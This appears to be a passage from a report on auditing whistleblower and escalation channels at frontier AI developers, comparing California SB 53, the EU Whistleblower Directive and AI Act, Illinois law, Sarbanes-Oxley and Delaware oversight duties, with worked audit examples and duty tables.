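OpenAI changed the top of its escalation path during 2024. In March it announced new governance guidelines, more board committees and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. Nover reported in *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee* that the board formed a Safety and Security Committee in late May to advise it on the risks of powerful AI. Sutskever had left that month, and OpenAI was being criticized for exit agreements that restricted what former staff could say.

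Altman, the chief executive, was one of the committee's first members, alongside Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. He was therefore helping to oversee his own company's safety decisions. In September OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body without him. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and the committee gained the power to delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

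This was an improvement on 2022 because a named group of directors now had to consider safety before a major release and could stop one. But OpenAI planned for its leadership to brief the committee on the company's safety evaluations, so executives still prepared most of what the committee would hear. The embedded assessors of 2026 give the committee information that executives do not prepare.

Staff who specialised in long-term risks might have been another such source. Soon after Sutskever left, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment Team, which worked on keeping very powerful AI under control. Later in 2024 it dissolved the AGI Readiness Team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI. Rosie Campbell, a member of that team, testified that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked the safety experience of their predecessors.

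### Records that would have settled the disputes

OpenAI's nonprofit structure depended on executives to keep the directors informed, but McCauley testified that by late 2023 the directors had "real doubts" about what Altman was telling them. Most of what they learned independently came from people who approached them privately, including Sutskever and Murati. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Nathan Labenz says he also took his findings to the board after testing GPT-4 for weaknesses before its release. He found that the board had not tried GPT-4 and did not know about its jailbreaks, which are ways around its safeguards.

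Private approaches can get round an obstructive executive, but they depend on somebody being brave or well connected enough to make them. They also tend to produce one person's selection of the evidence. An auditor at OpenAI in 2023 could have tested most of the competing accounts against ordinary company records:

- Board papers and minutes from late 2022 would show whether anyone mentioned ChatGPT before its launch, what the directors said afterwards, and exactly what Altman told them about the three enhancements.
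- The DSB's approval log, with dates and model versions, would show which enhancements it approved and whether it reviewed GPT-4 Turbo before release.
- Microsoft's deployment records for India, together with its messages to OpenAI, would date the test and show when Altman learned of it.
- Written legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo, or Kwon's own notes, would help to decide between Altman's account and Murati's.
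- The directors' correspondence for November 2023 would show whether a letter about a research advance arrived and who read it.
- Notes of interviews with the witnesses named in Sutskever's memo would show how far the directors had tested it. Judging by his testimony, nobody ever made any.

WilmerHale may have seen many of these among its 30,000 documents. An auditor could check the claim about the enhancements with far fewer. If the minutes record three approvals and the DSB's log contains only one, the directors received wrong information, whether Altman lied, misremembered or relied on somebody else's mistake. The auditor can then ask who prepared the figure and why no director saw the log.

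## What California and EU law require of internal channels

OpenAI's directors heard about staff complaints in 2023 mainly because a few people chose to approach them. California now requires the largest developers to share certain staff reports with their directors every quarter, and EU law sets deadlines for answering the person who made a report. Both laws cover only some people and some subjects, so an auditor has to work out who and what is covered before checking whether the deadlines were met.

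### California: who may report, and what

SB 53 became law in September 2025, the year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a much broader bill. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Most of the act is in the Business and Professions Code and requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The whistleblower provisions are in the Labor Code, starting at section 1107.

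California's SB 53 requires all frontier developers to notify staff of their rights and refrain from retaliation, but only large frontier developers must provide an anonymous channel. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's definitions. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

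Section 1107.1 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm after someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

It is unclear how many people SB 53's definition of a covered employee includes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives a broad reading that includes anyone who works on information security, because they help prevent the theft of model weights. On a narrow reading, the definition includes only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. A court may eventually have to choose between these readings. In the meantime, an auditor can ask the developer which one it uses and request a list of the employees it treats as covered.

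One of the two things covered employees may report is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Section 1107(a) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping human control, or committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

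They may also report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules. These rules cover more than disclosure, because section 22757.12(a) of the Business and Professions Code requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own published safety framework. For example, a developer breaks the law if its framework requires extra safeguards above some test score and it leaves them out.

### The anonymous process and the quarterly report to directors

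Under section 1107.1(e)(1), which Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) reproduces in full, a large frontier developer must provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. It must also send the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. An email address that accepts messages from throwaway accounts might satisfy the first requirement, but the developer also needs a way to send the updates.

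The monthly update requirement is easy to test. Suppose an employee reports a concern on 5 March and the developer sends updates on 2 April, 30 April and 20 June. The last gap is 51 days, so the developer missed at least one update. An auditor can check the gaps in every open case and then read the messages, since one that contains only "your report is important to us" gives neither the status of the case nor the action taken.

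The updates are required only for reports made through the anonymous process. A covered employee who tells a manager is protected from retaliation, because section 1107.1(a) includes disclosures to a person with authority over the employee. But the developer doesn't then have to send updates or tell the directors, unless it has made managers part of the process. Because people tend to raise concerns in conversation, a developer can comply fully while most concerns never enter the process.

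Section 1107.1(e)(2) requires the developer to share "the disclosures and responses" with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The wording suggests that giving them only the number of open cases is not enough. An auditor should compare each report with what the directors received to check whether shortening it removed a warning, as happened with the temperature warning before the Challenger launch.

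An exception lets the developer withhold a report from an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it, but does not require the developer to do so. The other directors must still receive the report. If a compliance officer forwards a complaint about the chief executive to the chief executive, the developer has not clearly breached the quarterly duty, although an auditor could argue that this process is unreasonable.

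Developers have two ways to meet the notice duty in section 1107.1(d). They can keep a notice on display in every workplace, give new staff an equivalent notice and periodically send one to remote staff. Or they can send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure everyone acknowledges it. A developer that has never sent an annual notice may therefore still comply. The acknowledgements are more useful to an auditor, who can compare the names with the developer's list of covered employees to see who is missing.

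### Objections to the California law, and the case for it

The Institute for Law & AI makes several objections. The Labor Code does not protect contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The harm threshold is far higher than in New York's general whistleblower law, which covers significant harm to even one person. Because the harm must come from a single incident, a model that might kill hundreds of people separately, over several months, may not count. A cyberattack that a human directs does not count, however large.

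The law also sets a lower standard for using the channel than for protection from retaliation. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to report anonymously, but needs reasonable cause for that belief to claim protection under section 1107.1(a). Someone who reports honestly on weak evidence may therefore have no claim under that section if the company identifies and punishes them. OpenAI's promise to protect good-faith reporters goes further than the section does.

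For breaches of SB 53's Labor Code duties, the Institute for Law & AI points to fines of up to $10,000, a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million. The act's fines of up to $1 million apply to the breaches listed in section 22757.15, such as false statements and unreported incidents, and the list does not include the Labor Code duties. A retaliation lawsuit could cost a company far more than $10,000, but failing to give directors their quarterly report is unlikely to lead to one.

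Section 22757.12(a)(9) requires a developer's safety framework to describe the internal governance practices that ensure the framework is implemented. A developer that lists its reporting channel among those practices and then neglects the channel has arguably failed to comply with its framework, which can bring the larger fine. An auditor should therefore check whether the framework lists the channel.

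Before SB 53, California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, protected staff who reported lawbreaking, but many AI risks break no law. SB 53 added a category of protected reports about dangers that are lawful. It also turned developers' safety promises into legal duties, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a broken promise to the authorities, whether or not SB 53 covers that employee. The Institute for Law & AI calls the law a great improvement overall and considers the quarterly sharing a valuable check on the internal channel.

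A reporting channel exists partly to catch what the people responsible for these risks have missed, so limiting coverage to those people is hard to defend on the ground that they are best placed to judge the risks. A developer can fix this without waiting for the legislature by opening its channel to everyone. From 2027, the state Attorney General must publish yearly aggregated figures on the reports it reviews from covered employees, which may show whether many people use the law.

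### The EU Whistleblower Directive

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937* sets minimum rules that each member state must write into national law. An auditor therefore tests a developer's Dublin office against the Irish statute and uses the Directive to see what that statute should contain. In a guide for people considering whether to report concerns about AI, Koivula and Koch note that all member states had adopted such laws by July 2025, but that the European Commission had found weaknesses in several, including in the protection against retaliation.

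Article 8 requires a channel at every private legal entity with 50 or more workers. A large American developer may employ fewer than 50 people in one European subsidiary and more in another, so an auditor needs the headcount for each. Entities with 50 to 249 workers may share resources for receiving and investigating reports, and any entity may hire an outside firm to run its channel.

The Directive protects a much wider group than SB 53. Article 4 covers contractors, job applicants, former staff and shareholders, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report. But Article 8(2) requires the company to open its channel only to its own workers. A contractor who tests models is protected from retaliation, but may have to take a concern to the authorities if the company's form requires a staff login.

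Article 9 sets out how the company must handle a report:

- An impartial person or department must follow it up diligently and stay in contact with the reporter. The Directive doesn't define impartial. A manager whose bonus depends on the release date would be a poor choice for a concern about the release.
- The company must acknowledge the report within seven days.
- It must give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. If it never sends one, the three months run from the end of the seven days, so silence gains it no extra time.

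Article 5(13) defines feedback as information on the action the company plans or has taken and on the grounds for it. A reply such as "We have looked into this and closed the case" does not meet this definition, even if it arrives on time, because it gives no grounds. EU law requires more here than California law, under which the update need only cover the status of the investigation and the action taken.

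The rules on identity also differ. Under Article 16 of the Directive, only authorised staff may know who made a report, unless the reporter explicitly consents or the law requires disclosure in an investigation or court case. This protection also covers details that could identify the reporter. A case file that omits the name but mentions "the only Finnish speaker on the evaluation team" would breach Article 16 if it went to anyone unauthorised. The Directive lets each member state decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports, but a person who reports anonymously and is later identified can still qualify for protection.

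Article 18 requires companies to record every report, so an auditor has a legal basis for expecting a complete case log. But companies must not keep reports longer than necessary, so a missing old case is not always suspicious. An auditor should ask for the deletion schedule before drawing conclusions.

The Directive has no counterpart to California's quarterly sharing, so a developer could meet every deadline in Article 9 without its directors hearing of a single report. Article 23 requires member states to set penalties for hindering reports, retaliating, bringing vexatious proceedings and revealing a reporter's identity, but not for late feedback.

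### When staff may go public

Article 10 lets staff in the EU report to a national authority without trying the internal channel first. Article 15 protects going to the press more narrowly, in two main situations.

In the first case, the person has reported to an authority, whether or not they reported internally first, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. Authorities have three months to respond, or six in justified cases. An unanswered internal report alone is not enough. In the second case, the person has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little chance of success, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

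According to the Institute for Law & AI, SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent.

### How Article 87 brought in the AI Act

The Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, which did not originally include the AI Act. Article 87 of the act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, extends the Directive to infringements of the act. The extension took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission had confirmed that date in November 2025, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*.

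Before then, a report about AI had to fit one of the Directive's existing areas. Koivula and Koch list product safety, consumer protection, data protection and the security of information systems as the most likely. A worker who reported in May 2026 that a chatbot leaked personal data could therefore rely on the Directive, but one who reported a purely technical breach of the AI Act might not. An auditor reviewing 2026 cases should first sort them by date.

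The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, amended the AI Act but did not change Article 87 or its starting date. It postponed most of the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028. Failing to meet a postponed rule is not yet an infringement, so a report of such a failure may fall outside Article 87 for now. The postponement does not affect the separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

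### The AI Office's tool and the Code of Practice

The AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has its own reporting tool. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox for anyone professionally connected to a provider of these models or of other systems the office supervises. People can submit a report anonymously in any EU language, track its progress and answer questions. The tool now covers more products than at its launch in November 2025 because the Digital Omnibus extended the office's remit to most AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model.

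The AI Office acknowledges a report within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it can handle the case, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Developers are not responsible for how this external route performs, but Article 9(1)(g) of the Directive requires companies to give workers clear information about external routes, including relevant EU bodies. A developer whose guidance still omits the AI Office should add it.

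The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part for the most advanced models, commits signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. Measure 8.3 gives examples of what this looks like:

- Anonymous surveys find that staff know the channels and are comfortable using them.
- Staff actively use the channels, and the company acts on reports appropriately.
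- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year.
- It does not retaliate against people who give the authorities well-founded information about systemic risks, the large-scale dangers the AI Act associates with these models.

These are indicators rather than duties, so a signatory that runs no survey has not broken the code. They are still useful audit criteria because they concern whether people use the channel, which neither SB 53 nor the Directive measures. Measure 8.1 is useful for auditing the upper end of the escalation path. It presumes that a signatory has allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, a specific board committee or independent body oversees systemic risk, and the executive who monitors that risk is not also in charge of research or products.

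The chairs who led the drafting thought existing whistleblower protections had gaps. They recommended a dedicated channel at the AI Office that would give whistleblowers the same rights as national channels, including on public disclosure. The tool provides that channel, but Koivula and Koch, writing before Article 87 took effect, expected whistleblowers to get the strongest protection by reporting to national authorities.

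### Illinois and New York

Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Large developers will have to provide an anonymous internal reporting process, send monthly updates to people who report concerns, and give officers and directors quarterly summaries. California's section 1107.1(e) already contains versions of all three requirements, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents them as going beyond California's rules. If "summaries" is accurate, the Illinois requirement may be weaker than California's, which obliges developers to share the disclosures and responses themselves.

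The subjects that staff can report are similar as well. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists violations of the act and substantial public safety risks arising from catastrophic AI risk. SB 315's annual audits begin in 2028, and a developer and its auditor should agree at the outset whether the audits include the reporting channel.

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower provisions, so it doesn't require developers to keep an internal channel. Staff there must rely on the state's general law. Congress has not yet passed a national law to fill this gap, and the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act mainly addresses retaliation.

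### One lawful concern under each regime

A good test of these laws is the case of the engineer who, ten days before a release, found that 300 unfinished attempts had been counted as failures. Suppose the engineer works on the infrastructure team, which maintains the test software, and not in the safety group. The error was unintentional and the safety framework has no rule about unfinished attempts, so nobody has broken a law yet.

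In San Francisco, the engineer may not be a covered employee. Maintaining the software that measures a risk could count as helping to address it, but a developer that reads the definition narrowly would disagree. The report's subject may not qualify either. A success rate between 12% and 42% does not establish a specific and substantial danger, and a cyberattack would count only if the model might carry it out without meaningful human oversight and cause catastrophic harm. The developer could probably refuse to accept this report through its anonymous channel without breaching section 1107.1.

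The legal position changes if the company releases the model and publishes the 12% figure as sound. Section 22757.12(e) prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. An executive who had read the engineer's message would struggle to rely on that exception. If the true rate is above 20% and the extra safeguards are missing, the developer may also have breached its framework. Section 1102.5 would then protect any employee who reported a violation to the authorities, but the report would come after the model's release.

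In Paris, the engineer's team doesn't matter, because the Directive covers all workers. The concern must still relate to a breach, but Article 5 includes reasonable suspicions of breaches that are very likely to occur, and conduct that defeats a rule's purpose. Under the Code of Practice, evaluations should be free of flaws that undermine their results, so an engineer could reasonably suspect that releasing a highly capable model on the basis of this test would infringe the AI Act. That argument is reasonable but untested, and it is weaker if the company plans to use the model only internally, where Koivula and Koch consider the coverage unclear.

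Once the Illinois law takes effect, an engineer in Chicago would probably face the same doubts as one in California. New York's general law protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even when no one has broken a law, so an engineer there would not need to show a catastrophic risk. The Code of Practice is voluntary, but it would easily cover the concern because its indicators refer to staff raising concerns about systemic risks, whatever their job title and whether or not anyone has broken a law.

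Even where the law applies, its deadlines are too long for this case. If the engineer reports on day 0, the EU acknowledgement may arrive on day 7, and the release follows on day 10. California's first monthly update is due around day 30, and EU feedback can come as late as about day 98. The directors might not see the report until the end of the quarter. If the developer met these deadlines, the auditor should record that it complied with the law and that the concern arrived too late to affect the decision.

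### Duties, evidence and breaches

The EU rows below list the Directive's minimum requirements, and national law may go further. From January 2027, Illinois will have its own versions of the duties on anonymous reporting, updates, quarterly reports and notices.

| Duty | Evidence to request | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| California: anonymous process for covered employees, §1107.1(e)(1) | Access to the live form, its login settings and the list of covered employees | Covered employees have no anonymous route, or cannot open it |
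| California: monthly update to the reporter, §1107.1(e)(1) | Dated messages for every report under investigation | A gap of more than a month, or updates that omit the status or the action taken |
| California: quarterly sharing with officers and directors, §1107.1(e)(2)(A) | Board papers, distribution lists and the case log for the same quarter | A report or response in the log never reached them |
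| California: exception for accused officers and directors, §1107.1(e)(2)(B) | Names of the accused and of everyone who received the report | The developer used the exception to withhold the report from people it did not accuse |
| California: notice of rights, §1107.1(d) | Workplace notices with onboarding and remote-staff records, or annual notices with acknowledgements | Covered employees received no clear notice by either method |
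| EU: channel at each entity with 50 or more workers, Article 8 | Headcount by legal entity and the procedure for each country | An entity above the threshold has no channel that its workers can use |
| EU: impartial handler and diligent follow-up, Article 9(1)(c)–(d) | Appointment letters, reporting lines and investigation notes | The handler investigated their own conduct, or did nothing |
| EU: acknowledgement within seven days, Article 9(1)(b) | Dates of receipt and reply | No acknowledgement by the seventh day |
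| EU: feedback within three months, Articles 5(13) and 9(1)(f) | The text and date of each reply | Late feedback, or feedback without the action and the grounds for it |
| EU: information on external routes, Article 9(1)(g) | Staff guidance and intranet pages | Workers cannot easily find how to report to the competent authorities |
| EU: confidential identity, Article 16 | Access logs for case files, consent forms and any legal orders | Anyone beyond authorised staff learned the identity without consent or a legal obligation |
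| EU: record of every report, Article 18 | Incoming messages, the case log and the deletion schedule | A report has no record, and lawful deletion does not explain its absence |

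## Getting concerns to the board: the Sarbanes-Oxley precedent

Under SB 53, directors receive staff reports quarterly, but executives can still run the channel those reports come through. For accounting complaints, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gives independent directors more control. At companies listed on a US stock exchange, they must set the complaint procedure themselves and can hire their own investigators.

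### Enron and WorldCom

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the Enron scandal, according to The Employment Law Group's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. Enron, an energy trading company, had hidden debts and losses in partnerships that its own finance chief ran. In August 2001 a vice president, Sherron Watkins, warned the chief executive, Kenneth Lay, in writing that the accounts might not survive scrutiny. She also warned him not to use Enron's regular law firm to investigate, because it had worked on some of the deals. Lay used the firm anyway, it advised against a wider investigation, and Enron was bankrupt by December.

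In 2002, Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit at the telephone company WorldCom, found that the company was recording ordinary running costs as long-term investments, which inflated its profits. The finance chief asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the chair of the board's audit committee instead, and within two weeks WorldCom announced a misstatement of $3.8 billion. Cooper could do this because her job already gave her access to the committee, which an accounts clerk with the same evidence would have found much harder to reach.

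### What section 301 requires

Section 301 of the Act gave that clerk a route. The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003) put the section into effect by barring stock exchanges from listing a company that fails any of five standards. Every member of the audit committee must be independent. The committee itself must appoint, pay and oversee the outside accountants. It must have authority to hire lawyers and other advisers, and the company must fund them.

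The remaining standard requires the committee to establish procedures for receiving, keeping and handling complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls or auditing. The procedures must include a way for employees to submit concerns confidentially and anonymously.

The law firm Faegre Drinker's *SEC Issues Final Rules on Listed Company Audit Committee Standards* explains that the SEC chose not to mandate specific procedures for handling complaints because it wanted companies to have flexibility. Law Journal Newsletters' *What to Do When an Audit Committee Complaint Arrives* (2005) noted that neither the Act nor the rules told a committee what to do with a complaint once it had one. A company could formally comply with section 301 by setting up a hotline and filing the complaints it received, without acting on them.

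Section 307 led to a stricter duty for lawyers. Under the SEC's rules, a company lawyer who sees evidence of a serious violation must generally report it to the chief legal officer or chief executive, and then to the directors if the response is inadequate. AI safety researchers have no comparable duty to keep escalating a concern.

### Who opens the reports

*Whistleblower Provisions of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie, advises companies to decide which people or departments will administer the procedures, get the audit committee's approval, and hire an outside hotline provider if they need one. In a common arrangement, the provider takes the report and gives the caller a case number, so that anonymous callers can answer follow-up questions. It then forwards the report to the general counsel, the compliance department or internal audit, where someone sorts it.

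Companies typically send a report to the committee chair at once if it accuses a senior officer or could significantly change the published accounts. The committee sees the rest in a quarterly summary of numbers, subjects and progress. This saves directors from reading complaints about expense claims, but it makes the person who sorts the reports a gatekeeper, as Lawrence Mulloy was for the shuttle boosters. Some companies limit that person's control by having the hotline provider also send certain categories of report directly to the chair. Ethico's *Sarbanes-Oxley Whistleblower Program Requirements* lists audit committees' lack of visibility into complaint data as a common failure. Ethico sells hotlines, so it has an interest in finding faults with existing ones, but an auditor can easily check for this fault.

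### Evidence on whether it worked

The effect of section 301 is hard to measure because most listed American companies had to comply by 31 October 2004, leaving researchers without a similar group of listed companies for comparison.

There is better evidence that employees are worth hearing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Most of that period came before section 301 took effect, so these figures are not evidence that the new channels work.

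Section 806 of the Act lets staff of public companies seek reinstatement and back pay if their employer punishes them for reporting what they reasonably believe is securities fraud, certain other frauds or a breach of SEC rules. Reporting to a supervisor is enough to qualify. Claims go first to OSHA, the agency that handled David Lochridge's complaint against OceanGate.

*Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), by the law professor Richard Moberly, examined more than 700 government decisions on retaliation claims from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's first three years. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the investigation stage and 6.5% of those that went on to a hearing. These figures do not measure how often companies retaliated, because some of the losing claims were surely weak and people with strong ones may have settled. Still, with win rates this low, an employee in 2005 would have been unwise to rely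 on the statute.

The law has since become more favourable to employees. In 2010, Congress lengthened the time limit for filing from 90 days to 180 and confirmed that section 806 covers subsidiaries in a public company's consolidated accounts. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that employees need not prove that the employer intended to retaliate, only that the report contributed to the punishment. Moberly's percentages are therefore a poor guide to the chances of a claim made today.

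### Digital Realty and people who report only internally

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a second protection against retaliation, with double back pay and direct access to federal court. Paul Somers tried to use it after Digital Realty Trust fired him in 2014. He had recently told senior management that his supervisor had eliminated internal controls (Haynes Boone, *Supreme Court Clarifies Whistleblower Under Dodd-Frank*). But he had not gone to the SEC or pursued a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley (Midpage, *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*, 2018).

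The Supreme Court ruled against him unanimously in 2018. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC, so it does not protect someone who has told only the company. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Limits Whistleblower Protections Under Dodd-Frank* points out that such a person can still use Sarbanes-Oxley if they file a complaint with the Department of Labor in time.

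Under the ruling, employees who follow company policy and tell their manager first have less protection than those who go straight to the SEC. JD Supra's *Supreme Court Rules on Whistleblower* concludes that the decision effectively requires people to report to the SEC if they want full protection. A developer that would rather hear about problems first can promise staff equivalent protection by contract. An auditor who finds no such promise should not treat reports to agencies as a sign of disloyalty.

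### Delaware's duty to monitor safety

Sarbanes-Oxley's complaint procedures cover accounting. The nearest equivalent for product safety comes from the courts of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Under a doctrine named after the *Caremark* case, shareholders can sue directors who made no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's central risks, or who set one up and consciously ignored it, though these claims are hard to win.

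*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose from a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products and laid off over a third of its workforce, according to Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. A shareholder alleged that Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee and no procedure for receiving regular safety reports, and that its minutes contained no discussion of repeated positive tests for listeria. The Delaware Supreme Court found these allegations enough for the claim to proceed, according to Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill*.

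Blue Bell's directors argued that the company had complied with food safety regulations. The court replied that nominal compliance did not imply that the board had its own monitoring system, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). A court could give the same reply to a developer that meets every SB 53 deadline.

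In 2021, a court applied this reasoning to aircraft in the shareholder lawsuit over Boeing's 737 MAX. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) recommends that directors document their safety oversight in a form they can produce when shareholders demand company records. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and the company agreed to create an ombudsman programme for employees' concerns.

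Neither court found the directors liable, because both rulings came before trial. Blue Bell was privately held, so the duty does not depend on a stock market listing. It already applies to the directors of OpenAI's Delaware business.

### How far the comparison holds

An audit committee that receives a complaint about revenue can consult published accounting standards and question the outside auditor, and the SEC can punish the company if the committee gets it wrong. A safety committee has much less guidance. For example, no accepted standard determines how many unfinished attempts invalidate a cyberattack test, and competent researchers may disagree.

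Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, describes how companies such as Anthropic write their own rules, apply them and monitor the results before laws are in place. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, considers monitoring the hardest part, because companies that discover a failure are tempted to suppress it. He writes that in cases from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew of the failures well before outsiders did.

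There is a case for copying section 301 even without settled safety standards, because it covers who receives a complaint and who pays for the investigation, and neither depends on agreement about what counts as safe. Enron collapsed despite settled accounting standards, and its outside auditor had approved the accounts. The model suits complaints that a developer has broken its own safety framework, because the framework supplies a standard. It is poorly suited to disputes over whether the framework is strict enough, which directors need independent technical advice to judge.

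A quarterly summary is riskier for safety than for accounting, because a company can correct its accounts years later but cannot recall stolen model weights. A safety committee also needs more filtering of the concerns it receives than an audit committee does, because AI developers pay people to find faults in models.

### The board bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic

Under an agreement with California's attorney general, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own thresholds. An internal Safety Advisory Group first assesses the risks, and the chief executive or a delegate then decides on the release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the nonprofit foundation's board, whereas many of its other directors also sit on the commercial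 company's board.

Anthropic relies more on who chooses its directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

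Commentators disagree about whether Anthropic's prospectus makes clear who can stop a release. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that the prospectus shows who can pause a release, and urges investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer such decisions to the board.

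An engineer with a warning can use OpenAI's arrangement more easily, because a named committee has stated power over releases. Anthropic's trust may produce more independent directors, but choosing directors is a slow way to respond to a problem found ten days before launch. At either company, an auditor would still need to check which staff concerns reach the directors.

### Which developers the Act covers

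Meta and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, have long been listed companies. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI is not yet listed, and Section 301 will apply to it only if it lists. In June the company said it had confidentially submitted a registration document but had not decided on timing (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026).

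Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the founders hold most of the votes. This exempts it from some governance requirements, but not from having an independent audit committee. New companies have 90 days to make a majority of the committee independent and a year to make all of it independent. An auditor visiting in December 2026 should therefore not treat one non-independent member as a breach.

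When a developer lists its shares, some safety concerns also become securities concerns. Anthropic's prospectus opens with a letter describing how the company held back its most capable model until it had built satisfactory safeguards. An employee who reasonably believed that such a statement misled investors could probably claim protection under section 806, whatever their job, but one who only thought the safeguards were too weak probably could not.

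### A rule for telling directors immediately

A developer could adapt the accounting model by sending most safety concerns to its board committee every quarter and a few to the committee's chair within 24 hours, using criteria such as the following.

| Notify the chair within 24 hours if | Reason | Records to check |
|---|---|---|
| The concern could change a release or training decision due before the committee next meets | The decision would come first | Release calendar and time of the notice |
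| It accuses an executive, a director or anyone who sorts reports | The accused could bury it | Everyone who opened the case file |
| Somebody may have misled directors, a regulator or an outside assessor about safety | Others are relying on false information | The original statement and any correction |
| Somebody has threatened or punished a person for raising a concern | Colleagues may stop reporting | Personnel decisions since the report |
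| A handler has refused to escalate and the reporter asks for the chair | One manager should not have the last word | The refusal and its reasons |

The chair should receive the reporter's own words and attachments. Managers may add comments but not edit the original. The engineer with the 300 unfinished attempts meets the first criterion because the release is close. The engineer does not have to prove that the model exceeds the threshold. The chair can then ask for a repaired test or hire someone to run it.

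Staff may overuse the last criterion, and a chair who receives fifty urgent notices a month will start to skim them. If this happens, the developer should give the chair an adviser who does not report to management, rather than let managers filter the notices again.

To test the rule, an auditor applies the criteria to every concern in the case log for one quarter, without first looking at how the developer classified them. Suppose 14 qualify, the chair received 11, and the committee's minutes or written decisions cover 9. The auditor should ask whoever sorted the reports why three concerns never reached the chair. Another two reached the chair but don't appear in the committee's records. The auditor should ask the chair about those two before concluding that nobody considered them, because lawyers often keep minutes short.

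## Reading the written procedure against ISO 37002

ISO 37002, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers the whole escalation procedure, from receiving a report to closing the case. Laws and stock exchange rules cover only parts of it, such as the deadline for a reply or which directors must receive complaints. An auditor can use the standard as a checklist for reading a developer's policy before interviewing anyone or opening a case file.

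### What ISO recommends

ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021) rests on the principles of trust, impartiality and protection. In practice, staff should have good reason to expect a fair hearing, nobody should handle a report about their own decisions, and reporting should not cost anyone their job. The guidance follows a report through four stages:

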